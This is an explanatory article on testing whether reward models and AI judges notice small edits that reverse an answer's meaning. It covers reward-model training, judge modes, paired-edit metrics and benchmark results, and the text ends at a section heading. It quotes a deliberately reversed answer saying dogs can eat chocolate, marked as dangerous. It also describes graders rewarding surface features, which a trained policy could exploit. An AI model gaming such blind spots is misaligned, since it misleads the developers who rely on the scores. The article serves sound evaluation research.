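# Do Reward Models and AI Judges Notice Small Edits That Reverse an Answer's Meaning?

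## Reward models, AI judges and edits that reverse an answer

Language models produce far more text than people can grade, so developers use other models as graders. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number estimating how much people would like the answer. An AI judge is a general language model prompted to score an answer, choose between two, or check one against a list of criteria. Developers use both kinds of grader to train new models and compare finished ones. The scores are useful for these purposes only if they depend on what an answer means.

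Suppose that a user asks whether a dog may eat chocolate. A good answer would be:

> No, your dog should not eat chocolate. Chocolate contains theobromine and caffeine, which dogs break down slowly, and a few ounces can make a small dog seriously ill.

Now change a handful of words:

> Yes, your dog can eat chocolate. Chocolate contains theobromine and caffeine, which dogs break down quickly, and a few ounces cannot make a small dog seriously ill.

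The second answer keeps 23 of the first answer's 28 words, in the same order, but its advice is the opposite and dangerous. According to *Leave Chocolate Out of Rover's Celebrations*, a US Food and Drug Administration page for pet owners, theobromine can cause mild signs of poisoning from about 9 milligrams per pound of body weight and severe signs from about 18. Six ounces of semisweet chocolate chips contain 816 milligrams. For a six-pound Chihuahua, that is 136 milligrams per pound, which could kill it without veterinary care.

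A working grader should give the second answer a much lower score. Whether it does depends first on how it arrives at a score.

### How a reward model arrives at a number

Training starts from comparisons. People, or models standing in for them, see a prompt with two answers and pick the one they prefer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, derives the standard method from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of choices between pairs. It gives each item a hidden strength p, and the probability that someone prefers item i to item j is p_i / (p_i + p_j). If each strength is written as e^r, the score r can take any value, and the probability depends only on the difference between two scores:

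P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training makes the choices in the data as probable as possible. For each pair, with y_c the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one, that means minimising the loss

−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

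The network that computes r is a language model with a different last layer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI researchers took out the layer that predicts the next word and put in a projection to one number. The usual design today is much the same. The network reads the prompt and the answer together, and a small "head" multiplies its final hidden state h(x, y), the list of numbers it holds at the last token, by a learned list of weights w:

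r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

Some versions, including the one in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), add a constant, which cancels when one score is subtracted from another. The reward gap between an original answer y and its edited counterpart y′ is therefore w · (h(x, y) − h(x, y′)). The difference between the two chocolate answers affects this gap only if it changes the last hidden state along the direction of w. The network could represent the reversal clearly in a direction perpendicular to w, and the score would stay the same.

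The Bradley-Terry formula also converts the gap between two scores into a predicted preference rate. A gap of 0 predicts an even split between the answers, a gap of 0.1 predicts that people prefer the original 52.5% of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. A reward model that scores the correct chocolate answer 0.1 higher ranks the two answers correctly, but it also predicts that people would choose the advice that poisons the dog nearly half the time. If the same model added 0.5 for a tidy layout and only the dangerous answer had one, the dangerous answer would win by 0.4.

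In principle, training should widen such gaps. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* points out, each pair's gradient (the correction it makes to the model) carries the factor 1 − σ(gap), so pairs with similar scores count most. The factor is about 0.48 at a gap of 0.1 and 0.12 at a gap of 2. But for the weights w, this factor multiplies the difference between the two answers' hidden states, so the correction is still small if those states are nearly the same. Also, the two answers in an ordinary preference pair are sampled separately and tend to differ in many ways, and the loss doesn't indicate which difference decided the choice.

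### Three ways to use an AI judge

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to use an AI judge, which are still the usual ones.

In single-answer grading, the judge sees a question and one answer and gives a score. It can check the edited chocolate answer only against its own knowledge. Zheng and colleagues warned that a judge grading this way may miss subtle differences between answers, and that absolute scores may shift when the judge model changes.

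In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. The chocolate answers would then appear side by side, with their contradiction visible. But the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models compared. Verdicts can also depend on which answer comes first, so careful users run each pair in both orders.

Reference-guided grading adds a correct answer to the prompt. A judge given a vet's answer only has to detect that the edited answer contradicts it. This can help a lot. In a small test on ten maths questions, each run in both orders, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases with the default prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference. Current models are much better at maths, so these rates are out of date, but the reason for supplying a reference is the same.

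The judge's instructions matter as well as the mode. The comparison prompt that Lambert reprints from MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, lists six factors to consider, which are helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The edited chocolate answer fails on accuracy and helpfulness but loses almost nothing on the other four. Many developers now use a rubric, a written list of criteria, to focus the judge on what matters, but this works only if the judge follows the criteria closely. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test of this on 1,000 health conversations in which the answer stayed fixed and the criterion was reversed. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of pairs with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA, two families of open models. Some of the failures may come from faulty reversals, because a small model, Mistral-7B,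 wrote the reversed criteria and the researchers checked them by hand only qualitatively, but it is hard to attribute most of the failures to this.

### Where the scores go

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, has three steps in Lambert's outline. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally they let the language model, now called the policy, write answers to a large set of prompts, score each answer with the reward model, and adjust the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, give the quantity that this last step maximises. Leaving out an optional term, it is the average of

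R(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

where R is the reward, π is the policy, π₀ is the model it started from, and β sets the price of drifting away from that starting point. The facts about chocolate appear nowhere in this expression except through R. If both chocolate answers earn the same reward, the reward gives the policy no reason to prefer the true one.

Reward models can also be used without further training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, a system generates several answers and returns the one the reward model scores highest, so only the order of the scores matters. AI judges grade benchmark answers, rank models on leaderboards and check outputs against rubrics. Lambert notes that many developers also use them instead of people to produce preference data. If a judge misses a reversal there, it becomes a wrong label in the next model's training set.

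### Which edits reverse an answer

A reversing edit is a small edit that makes an answer assert or advise the opposite of what it did before, or break a rule it had followed. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, classify edits by their effect on the correct verdict, and observe that changing two words can alter that verdict while rewriting a paragraph can leave it unchanged. The effect also depends on the criterion. A change of register matters if the judge is marking tone, but not if it is checking whether a claim fits its evidence.

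The simplest edit that reverses meaning adds or removes a negation. *ALEE* (2026), a test for models that turn sentences into vectors, treats this separately from replacing a word with its antonym, such as "good" with "bad", which leaves no "not" for a reader to notice. The two edits also differ slightly in meaning, since a food that is not good for dogs isn't necessarily bad for them. *ALEE* also includes role swaps, which change who did what to whom but keep nearly all the words. Role swaps are a particular concern in law. In *LexFlip*, Baral (2026) made small edits to sentences from two Quebec statutes on cars and driving, including one that swaps "the insured" and "the insurer". A similar edit can shift the burden of proof, as when "the plaintiff must prove consent" becomes "the defendant must prove consent". In a legal brief, an error like that misstates the law. *Who Checks the Citations?*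 (2026), a test of tools that check legal citations, includes misrepresented content among the errors planted in its 1,300 excerpts.

Other edits reverse an answer by making it depart from what the user or operator asked for. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) altered good answers to do less than requested, ignore a required format or get a required sequence wrong. Every statement in such an answer may still be true. The table applies each kind of edit to the chocolate case and adds three small edits that reverse nothing.

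| Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted negation | Dogs should not eat chocolate. | Dogs should eat chocolate. |
| Antonym | Chocolate is dangerous for dogs. | Chocolate is safe for dogs. |
| Swapped roles | Dogs break down theobromine more slowly than people. | People break down theobromine more slowly than dogs. |
| Broken rule ("always refer the owner to a vet") | If your dog has eaten some, call your vet. | If your dog has eaten some, keep it indoors. |
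| Wrong number, no reversal | An ounce of semisweet chips has 136 mg of theobromine. | An ounce of semisweet chips has 163 mg of theobromine. |
| Removed hedge, no reversal | Chocolate may cause seizures in dogs. | Chocolate causes seizures in dogs. |
| Widened claim, no reversal | Chocolate is toxic to dogs. | Chocolate is toxic to all animals. |

A grader should also mark down the last three, but they test something else. Doddapaneni and colleagues list "opposite fact" separately from wrong names and from wrong numbers, such as 1887 for 1987. Only 91 of their 2,400 altered answers are opposite facts, so an average over the whole set mostly reflects other kinds of error. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to rate how similar a text was to an altered copy. All seven lowered their ratings most for a negation, less for a swapped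 name and least for "and" in place of "or". The researchers suggest this is because a negation asserts the opposite, while a new name keeps the claim and changes its subject.

The line between reversing an answer and merely changing it is not sharp. Baral counts replacing "must" with "may" as a reversal of legal force, although the change makes a duty optional rather than forbidden. Changing a number can also reverse an answer. If an answer put the threshold for severe poisoning at 180 milligrams per pound instead of 18, the Chihuahua's dose of 136 would seem well below it, and the extra digit would have reversed the advice for that dog.

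### Why a grader might miss a reversal

A person who reads the two chocolate answers together sees the difference at once, and any capable language model has the relevant fact. The scores may not reflect the difference, though, because graders rely on features such as topic, length, tone, layout and wording, which are nearly identical in the two answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models preferred answers with jargon and vague statements far more than people did. Chen and colleagues built predictors that used only surface form and reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public label sets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. A grader can therefore do fairly well on ordinary pairs while using little of their meaning, but surface features don't help it choose between the two chocolate answers.

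*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier findings that reward models treat expressed confidence as a sign of quality and can score a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one. Both chocolate answers are equally blunt, but an edit that changed "probably not" to "yes" might raise the score through its firmer tone by more than the error lowered it.

Shared wording can mislead in a similar way. People usually reverse a statement by adding or swapping a word, but choose new words to restate it faithfully. In the texts that *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) examines, natural reversals had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, on a scale from 0 to 1, while faithful full rewrites had about 0.06. Anything that measures closeness by shared words will therefore rate the reversal as closer to the original than the faithful rewrite. Automatic similarity measures come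 close to doing this. On Baral's edited statutes, one widely used measure gave the reversed sentence 0.982, compared with 1 for the original and 0.193 for an unrelated sentence.

An AI judge did better in the same study, though not well. It rated how far each edited sentence kept the legal meaning of the original, giving identical sentences 10 out of 10, unrelated ones 1.06 and reversed ones 6.69. Baral attributes the high score for reversals more to the rubric than to the model, because the rubric took off one point per error, so a complete reversal lowered the score little more than a slip did. The judge marked reversals down much more when a bare instruction replaced the detailed list of error types. The result comes from a single judge model and from edits made to a template, but a judge using a rubric that counts errors would score the chocolate answer just as leniently.

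A model that can solve a problem can still grade answers to it wrongly. Zheng and colleagues describe an elementary maths problem that GPT-4 solved when asked directly but graded incorrectly because the answers it was judging misled it. Aksoy and colleagues cite psychological research in which people also routinely overlook altered meanings in otherwise coherent text. Reward models learn from people's choices, so their training labels may already contain some of these oversights.

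## How paired-edit tests are designed and scored

On an ordinary benchmark, a grader may prefer the better answer because it is longer, tidier or truer, and the grader's accuracy does not show which. A paired-edit test rules out most of these explanations by changing one thing that matters in an answer and comparing the grader's scores for the two versions. Most of the rules for these tests come from two 2020 papers on testing language software in general.

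### Contrast sets and CheckList

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* that a standard test set usually comes from the same source as the training data and shares its quirks. In one well-known set of sentence pairs, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear when one sentence implies the other, so a model can partly guess the label from the vocabulary.

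Their remedy was for a dataset's authors to edit their own test items by hand, in small ways that usually change the correct label. Let d(x, x′) be some measure of distance between two texts. The local decision boundary around an item x is the set of all nearby texts with their correct labels:

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

A contrast set is any sample from this set, usually chosen so that the new label y′ differs from the old one. In practice, an expert decides what counts as a small change instead of computing d. A model has contrast consistency on a contrast set if it gets every item right, including the original. This is a harder standard than accuracy, because a model guessing between two labels gets half of the items right but gets both items in a pair right only a quarter of the time.

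Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets. One was DROP, a reading test where the edits included changing "shortest" to "longest". A strong model of the time scored 79.9 out of 100 on the original DROP items and 54.2 on the edited ones, and was consistent on only 39% of sets. The fall was smaller on film reviews, from 93.8% to 84.2%. The researchers also took some of the tests themselves and scored 94.3% on original reviews and 93.9% on edited ones, so the edits had not simply made the task harder. These models are long out of date, but tests of graders still use the same method.

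They also warn against choosing edits by watching a particular model fail, because the test would then measure that model's weaknesses. They add that a contrast set can show that a model is wrong near an item but not that it is right, because no one can label every nearby text. For example, a grader that catches ten reversals of the chocolate answer might still miss another.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) drew on software engineering to design CheckList, a method with three kinds of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with known answers, such as recognising that "The food is not poor" isn't a complaint. An invariance test makes an edit that should not change the output, such as replacing Cuba with Canada in a tweet about flights. A directional expectation test makes an edit that should move the output in a known direction, such as adding "You are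 lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline.

Invariance and directional tests compare two outputs, so they don't require a correct label for either one. This makes them well suited to graders, because anyone who knows about dogs can tell that the reversed chocolate answer deserves a lower score than the original, even though nobody can say whether the original deserves 8 or 9 out of 10.

Ribeiro and colleagues counted a failure only if the predicted sentiment rose by more than 0.1 after they added the insult. Google's commercial sentiment model still failed in 34.6% of cases, but a model whose output never changed would have passed every time. That rule is too weak for testing reversals, where a model should pass only if its score falls.

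### Two numbers for one grader

Chen and colleagues turned the invariance and directional tests into a pair of numbers for AI judges. Fix the criterion, and let J(x) be the judge's verdict on a text x and Tx the same text after an edit T. Then

S = Pr[J(x) = J(Tx)], for edits that should not change the verdict

R = Pr[J(x) ≠ J(Tx)], for edits that should change it

S is the judge's invariance and R is its sensitivity. Both depend on the texts and edits in the test as well as on the judge, so a profile (S, R) means little unless the tester reports which edits were used.

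A judge's score on meaning-preserving edits does not limit its score on meaning-reversing edits, or vice versa. The proof uses a hypothetical judge that keeps its verdict with probability s after a preserving edit and changes it with probability r after a reversing one. No edit belongs to both groups, so s and r can each take any value from 0 to 1. Real graders are more constrained, but the proof does show that a judge's success at ignoring changes in length, layout and tone implies nothing about whether it notices reversals. Most earlier work on judge reliability measured only how well judges ignore such changes.

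A judge that gives every answer the same verdict has the profile (1, 0), while one that changes its verdict after every edit has the profile (0, 1). Both are useless, though each has a perfect score on one of the two measures. Averaging the two scores gives both judges 0.5. Pooling all the edits into a single accuracy can be worse. If 90% of the edits in a test are paraphrases, the judge that never changes its verdict gets 90%. Chen and colleagues therefore never report R without S for the same judge.

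Comparing R with 1 − S, the rate at which harmless edits change the verdict, also helps distinguish sensitivity from noise. A judge that changes its verdict at random 30% of the time, whatever the edit, has S = 0.7 and R = 0.3, even though it isn't detecting reversals in meaning.

Two judges can also look different only because they have different thresholds for changing a verdict. Suppose judge A is no better than random at any threshold, so its sensitivity and invariance always add up to 1. Judge B always has 0.05 more invariance than A at the same sensitivity, so B is the better judge. But if the test measures A at an invariance of 0.10 and a sensitivity of 0.90, and B at an invariance of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 0.10, A appears nine times as sensitive. At B's invariance of 0.95, A would have a sensitivity of only 0.05, half of B's.

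For this reason, Chen and colleagues compared judges at matched invariance. Commercial judges don't expose an internal threshold, so the researchers asked each judge for a grade and converted the grades into verdicts using their own cut-off. Varying the cut-off gives a curve of (S, R) points for each judge. They then took R at a point on each curve where S was at least 0.90. At these points, the seven judges averaged S = 0.945 and R = 0.319.

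### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester collects 100 good answers and makes a reversed version and a paraphrase of each. An AI judge scores all 300 texts one at a time on a scale of 1 to 5. The table shows how the scores changed.

| Score of original → score of edited answer | Reversed | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| 5 → 5 | 32 | 48 |
| 5 → 4 | 18 | 12 |
| 5 → 1 | 10 | 0 |
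| 4 → 5 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 → 4 | 18 | 28 |
| 4 → 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 → 1 | 6 | 0 |

Paired accuracy is the share of pairs in which the original scores higher than its reversal, and it depends on how ties are counted. In a set of 100 pairs, the original scores higher in 42, lower in 8 and the same in 50. Paired accuracy is then 42% if ties count as wrong, 67% if each tie counts as half, 84% (42 of 50) if ties are dropped, and 92% if ties count as right.

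Sensitivity and invariance depend on what the tester calls a change of verdict:

| What counts as a change | Invariance S | Sensitivity R |
|---|---|---|
| Any change of score | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Crossing a pass mark of 5 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| Crossing a pass mark of 4 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| A move of two points or more | 1.00 | 0.16 |

If the tester requires an invariance of at least 0.90, the best sensitivity is 0.24. The sensitivity in the first row is twice that, but 24 of the 100 paraphrases also changed the score. The formula for R also counts score changes in the wrong direction. In 8 of the 50 changes in the first row, the judge scored the reversed answer higher than the original, which is worse than not noticing the edit.

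The average reward gap is 0.76 points. Raw gaps are hard to compare between graders, especially reward models, whose scores have no fixed range. Dividing by a standard deviation helps, but there are at least three to choose from. The gap is 1.55 standard deviations using the original answers' scores (SD 0.49), 0.69 using the scores of originals and reversals together (SD 1.10), and 0.55 using the 100 differences between paired scores (SD 1.38). The average also hides how unevenly the judge penalizes reversals. The 16 reversals that fell to a score of 1 account for 58 of the 76 points in the total gap, while half of the reversals lost no points.

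So the same scores could be reported as 92% accuracy and a gap of 1.55 standard deviations, or as 42% accuracy and a sensitivity of 0.16. There is also sampling error. With 100 pairs, the 95% interval around 42% runs from about 32% to 52%, and it is wider if several of the edits come from the same answer, since those edits are not independent. To account for this, Chen and colleagues average within each original text first and resample whole originals when they compute intervals.

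### Ties and the width of the scale

The many ties in this example are realistic, because judges tend to bunch their scores near the top of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models score answers one at a time from 5,000 ordinary preference pairs. In 50.1% of pairs, Llama 70B gave the answer GPT-4 preferred a higher score on a scale of 1 to 5. Counting ties as correct raises that figure to 92.6%. Breaking ties at random also inflates a judge's accuracy. In their example, a judge that is right on 40% of pairs, wrong on 10% and tied on the other 50% gets 65%.

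A wider scale reduces ties but doesn't necessarily add information. When Girrbach and colleagues moved to a scale of 1 to 10, Llama's ties fell from 42.5% of pairs to 27.1%. Its correct orderings rose by 11.1 percentage points and its wrong ones by 4.3, so the extra grades carried some information. For InternLM2.5 20B, correct orderings rose by 17.4 points and wrong ones by 17.8, about what we would expect if it had ordered the formerly tied pairs at random.

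More grades also give a judge more room to be inconsistent. *JudgeSense* (2026) measures how much judges' decisions shift when their instructions are reworded. For 19 judges rating coherence on a five-point scale, merging the grades into "high" and "low" removed 59% of the measured shift. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026), one judge's accuracy on school science answers fell from 76% with two labels to 57% with five. But *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that judges agreed best with people on a scale of 0 to 5, and Doddapaneni and colleagues found that judges caught slightly more planted errors with five grades than with three. No number of grades is best for every purpose, and results from scales with different numbers of grades are hard to compare.

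The nominal width of a grading scale can also be misleading. Every judge that Chen and colleagues tested used at least seven different grades, but some grades were so rare that the number of usable cut-offs ranged from two to nine. Even at a setting meant to remove randomness, one judge gave the same text the same grade only 41% of the time.

One way to avoid ties is to look at the probabilities behind the printed grade. Girrbach and colleagues multiply each grade n by the probability that the judge assigns to it and add up the results:

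score = Σ n · p(n)

Suppose a judge assigns 90% probability to a grade of 5 and 10% to a 4 for the original answer, and 60% and 40% for the reversed answer. It would most likely print a 5 for both, but the probability-weighted scores are 4.9 and 4.6. For most of the judges tested, weighted scores ranked ordinary pairs at least as well as printed grades did.

Continuous scores create another problem, which affects every reward model. Two different texts almost never get exactly the same score, so even a harmless paraphrase changes it. Applied literally, the formulas would give nearly every reward model the useless profile (0, 1). The tester has to choose a margin below which a difference counts as no change, and should use the same margin for paraphrases and reversals.

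*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) describes a workbench that developers can use to test their own judges. The developer supplies the judge and some sample items, and a planning model proposes edits to the judge's instructions, its rubric, the user's question or the answer. Each edit comes with an expected result, either no change or a change in a stated direction. A second model writes the edits, a third rejects those that don't meet their specification, and the workbench runs the judge on the rest. It also reruns the judge on unedited items to measure how often the verdict changes without an edit. In one example, the verdict changed 4.0% of the time on unedited items and 15.9% of the time after the lines of the rubric were reordered.

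In the same example, the developer counted a score as stable if a harmless edit moved it by up to one point on a 10-point scale, but counted any fall after a harmful edit as detection. A one-point fall could therefore count as stability after a paraphrase and as detection after a reversal. Under that rule, the invented judge above would have S = 1.00 and detect 42% of reversals, a better combined result than any single margin would give it.

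### One answer or both

A judge given both chocolate answers only has to pick the true one, while a judge given only the reversed answer has to detect the error without the other answer for comparison. Pairwise results are therefore a poor predictor of how well a judge grades single answers. Reward models always score one answer at a time, even when those scores are used to compute paired accuracy, so it is fairer to compare them with judges that grade single answers.

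The modes also need different definitions of failure. Doddapaneni and colleagues counted a single-answer judge as failing if its score did not change. A pairwise judge, shown each pair in both orders, failed if it did not choose the original. A judge with a reference answer failed if it gave the edited answer full marks. This last rule favours harsh graders. Llama-3-70B seemed to catch nearly every error under this rule, but it gave full marks to only 13% of answers with harmless edits.

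Some edits have no clear expected result. If a judge compares two different answers and the tester damages the worse one, the verdict should stay the same, so Hassell and colleagues don't use directional edits with pairwise judges. They also leave out answers already at the bottom of the scale, since those scores can't fall. For the same reason, a test of reversals needs originals that the grader rates highly.

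### Reversing the whole answer or one sentence

The reversed chocolate answer in the previous section is consistent. It permits chocolate and gives false reasons for permitting it, so a grader needs to know something about dogs to reject it. But suppose that the tester reverses only the first sentence:

> Yes, your dog can eat chocolate. Chocolate contains theobromine and caffeine, which dogs break down slowly, and a few ounces can make a small dog seriously ill.

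This answer recommends something and then says that it causes serious illness, so a grader could catch the edit from the contradiction alone, without knowing anything about theobromine. Many tests use edits of this kind. For example, the "opposite fact" edits of Doddapaneni and colleagues negate one fact inside a longer answer, and the surrounding text may reveal the error.

One-sentence reversals aren't always easier to catch, however. The rest of a long answer is still correct and useful, so a grader that forms an overall impression may take off very little. If the reversed sentence is a side remark unconnected to the rest, it may not contradict anything. Making both a one-sentence reversal and a complete reversal of each answer would help separate the causes. A grader that catches the one-sentence reversals but misses the complete ones is probably relying on contradictions rather than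 knowledge of the subject.

If every edit turns a true answer into a false one by adding "not", a grader that lowers the score of any answer containing "not" will pass. The tester can guard against this by also turning false answers into true ones, whose scores should rise. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) point out in *RATE* that the two directions can give different results, since the average effect of removing a quality from answers that have it can differ from that of adding it to answers that lack it.

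### Edits that do not match their labels

All of these measures assume that each edit reverses or preserves the answer's meaning as intended. Large tests usually leave the editing to software, which makes mistakes. Deng and colleagues used an automatic tool to replace words in pupils' answers with supposed synonyms. One question asked what happens when someone closes a switch in a circuit, and the correct answer was that the motor will run. A pupil wrote "The motor will go on," which the tool changed to "The alarm will go off." The judge correctly marked the new answer wrong, but the test counted this as a failure to handle a harmless synonym.

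Another substitution in the same study produced a sentence about topaz's hardness that began "It is harder than like even the major minerals". The judge rejected that one too, but for a bad reason, claiming that the pupil had named quartz. Synonym substitution reduced the judge's accuracy more than any other edit in the study, while paraphrasing hardly affected it. Deng and colleagues suggest that changed meanings and broken grammar may explain part of the drop. In a profile, such faulty substitutions lower S and make the judge look less stable than it is.

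Language models can also go wrong when they have clear instructions. Chen and colleagues asked one to lengthen scientific sentences without changing what they claimed. It inserted phrases such as "as is often observed", which sound like filler but add a claim about frequency. In a batch of 46 sentences, most of the human readers thought the meaning had changed in 67.4%. Three rewrites of the instructions did not solve the problem. A program that rejected sentences containing phrases from a fixed list brought the rate down to 10.9%.

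A rewrite may reverse the meaning correctly and still change other things. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typing errors while rewriting an answer, whatever else they had asked it to change. Suppose that a reversal should cost 0.5 points of reward and that tidier spelling earns 0.3. If the original has typing errors and the reversed version doesn't, the measured gap is only 0.2. Their solution is to rewrite twice. The model reverses the answer and then reverses it back, and the tester compares the two rewritten versions:

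gap = R(x, reversed back) − R(x, reversed)

Both versions now have clean spelling, so the 0.3 cancels and the gap is 0.5. The method assumes that the side effects are similar in both directions and that they add to the reward separately from the meaning. If the model used a more cautious tone whenever it wrote a false answer, that change would not cancel.

A judge's detection rate also depends on which model writes the edits, because some models' errors are harder to spot. Hassell and colleagues repeated their tests with two different models writing the edits. The rate at which judges caught harmful edits differed by 7.5 points on average, while the rate at which harmless edits changed the verdict differed by 0.5 points. On school maths problems, the judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash caught 48.6% of the errors written by one model and 67.6% of those written by the other.

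One safeguard is to have another language model check the edits. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested this on pairs of sentences in which one is meant to be more grammatical, using datasets that record each person's judgment. In the English dataset, about 20 people judged each of 348 pairs. A checker should flag the 19 pairs for which no more than half the people chose the sentence that the designers intended.

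When choosing the better sentence, the three models tested agreed with the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, slightly more than a panel of five people did. But the models found only 9% to 20% of the pairs with doubtful labels, while a single person found 47%. Most labels were right, so a checker could agree with nearly all of them and still be bad at finding the doubtful ones.

In English and Quebec French, the main checker also flagged some pairs whose labels people supported. Ten small open models scored 18.9 points lower on these pairs than on the supported pairs that the checker accepted. Removing every flagged pair raised the models' scores by 5.6 points, while removing the same number of pairs at random made no difference. In Dutch, the gap between flagged and accepted pairs was 13.4 points. The order of the models hardly changed, so this kind of filtering mostly inflates all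 their scores.

These results concern grammar, but a similar problem arose in an early version of the test by Chen and colleagues, who used a model to check whether each edit really made a claim stronger. The model rejected all 12 edits that made a claim firmer, for example by removing a hedge. Each time, its output described the change but labeled it unimportant. Keeping that filter would have limited the test to edits that a model already classifies as important, and the judges would have looked more sensitive than they are.

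### Letting people decide the direction of an edit

Chen and colleagues then had people make the decision. They were studying overclaiming, or saying more than the evidence supports, so most of their edits made a claim broader or firmer rather than reversing it. The procedure would also work for reversals.

One family of models wrote the edits, a second checked mechanical points, such as whether the facts and register had stayed the same, and the judges came from a third. Three paid annotators with knowledge of the field then independently labelled all 478 pairs. They saw the two sentences in random order, along with the evidence, but did not know which sentence was the original, what kind of edit had been made or how any model had assessed the pair. Each batch mixed harmless and harmful edits, so the annotators couldn't infer the label from the batch.

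For each pair, annotators said which sentence claimed more than the evidence allowed, or answered "neither" or "cannot tell". They also quoted the words that went too far and said whether the two sentences stated the same facts. The quotations show what annotators disagreed about. The majority answer became the label, and an edit counted towards R or S only if that label matched its intended effect.

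Before collecting any labels, the researchers set a minimum agreement of 0.75 between pairs of annotators. They dropped any type of edit that fell below it. They used plain agreement because the usual correction for chance gives misleadingly low scores when nearly every answer is the same. On changes of register, for instance, the annotators agreed 97.6% of the time, but the corrected figure was only 0.324.

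Overall agreement was 0.852. Of the 288 edits meant to change the verdict, 246 were kept, but only 96 of the 190 harmless ones were. Two of the five harmless types, both of which made sentences longer, failed the agreement rule, partly because the instructions didn't say whether adding a more precise description of something already named changes the claim. One annotator usually thought it did, and the other two almost never did. The researchers concluded that people don't share a clear standard for such edits and left them out of the measure of invariance.

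Full reversals should cause fewer disputes, since most people can tell "should" from "should not". Borderline cases such as "must" and "may" would still have to be settled before the test begins. If most annotators wrongly believe that an edit changes the correct verdict, a judge that rightly ignores it gets a lower sensitivity score. Chen and colleagues treat their invariance figure as an upper limit because only three types of harmless edit remained, and a wider range could only uncover more failures.

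## Tests of reward models on closely matched answers

The most direct test of a reward model would add or remove one "not" in a good answer and compare the rewards for the two versions. It would also paraphrase the answer to measure how much the reward changes when the meaning stays the same. Four searches of the preprint server arXiv found no study that does this with ordinary prose answers. The closest studies test reward models on answers to similar questions, answers with a planted error, legal analyses that put the burden of proof on the wrong party, and programs with one wrong symbol. Results range from worse than chance to perfect.

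### Similar questions with different answers

Shen and colleagues built the earliest of these benchmarks, Contrast Instructions, which varies the question instead of the answer. They searched four datasets for pairs of prompts with similar wording but different correct answers. The datasets covered question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrasing. Each pair had to score between 0.75 and 0.9 on a sentence-similarity model, where 1 means identical. In one pair, the first prompt asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow) and the second asks for those in additive models (red, green and blue).

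Call the two prompts x_A and x_B and their correct answers y_A and y_B. The benchmark then checks a reward model R in two ways:

Response consistency: R(x_A, y_A) > R(x_A, y_B)

Instruction consistency: R(x_A, y_A) > R(x_B, y_A)

Shen and colleagues trained reward models from LLaMA-7B, an open model from 2023. Averaged over the four datasets, the models passed the response check on 53.6% of pairs and the instruction check on 49.4%. Random guessing would pass 50%. Three of the researchers took the same tests on 100 pairs, and their majority vote was right 82.8% of the time on the response check and 81.7% on the instruction check.

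The score for instruction consistency is less damning than it looks. A reward model's training loss only ever compares two answers to the same prompt. If we add any amount c(x) that depends on the prompt alone to every reward, the gaps in the loss stay the same:

[r(x, y_c) + c(x)] − [r(x, y_r) + c(x)] = r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)

Training therefore leaves c(x) undetermined, so a comparison across two prompts includes an arbitrary difference, c(x_A) − c(x_B). Because of this difference, a reward model could perfectly rank answers to the same prompt and still fail the instruction check.

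That explanation does not apply to response consistency, where the results were especially poor for summaries, at 47.7%. In the paper's example, one news article is about a woman who lost her home in a storm on Staten Island, and the other is about an English couple who had a daughter after fertility treatment. If the other pairs are similar, the reward model preferred the summary of the wrong article about half the time. The two summaries have different subjects and few words in common, so the reward model failed to use the prompt rather than missing a small edit. Some other pairs are ambiguous, which may partly explain why people scored only about 82%. For example, two tweets about the quarterback EJ Manuel being picked first have "correct" paraphrases that would each fit either tweet.

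Later reward models vary widely on a similar test. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, tested eight of them on 134 pairs in which the worse answer is a fluent answer to a related question. The models ranked between 44.8% (RM-Mistral-7B) and 90.3% (Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B) of the pairs correctly. Some widely available models still have the problem that Contrast Instructions exposed, though the best have largely overcome it.

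### One planted error and three styles

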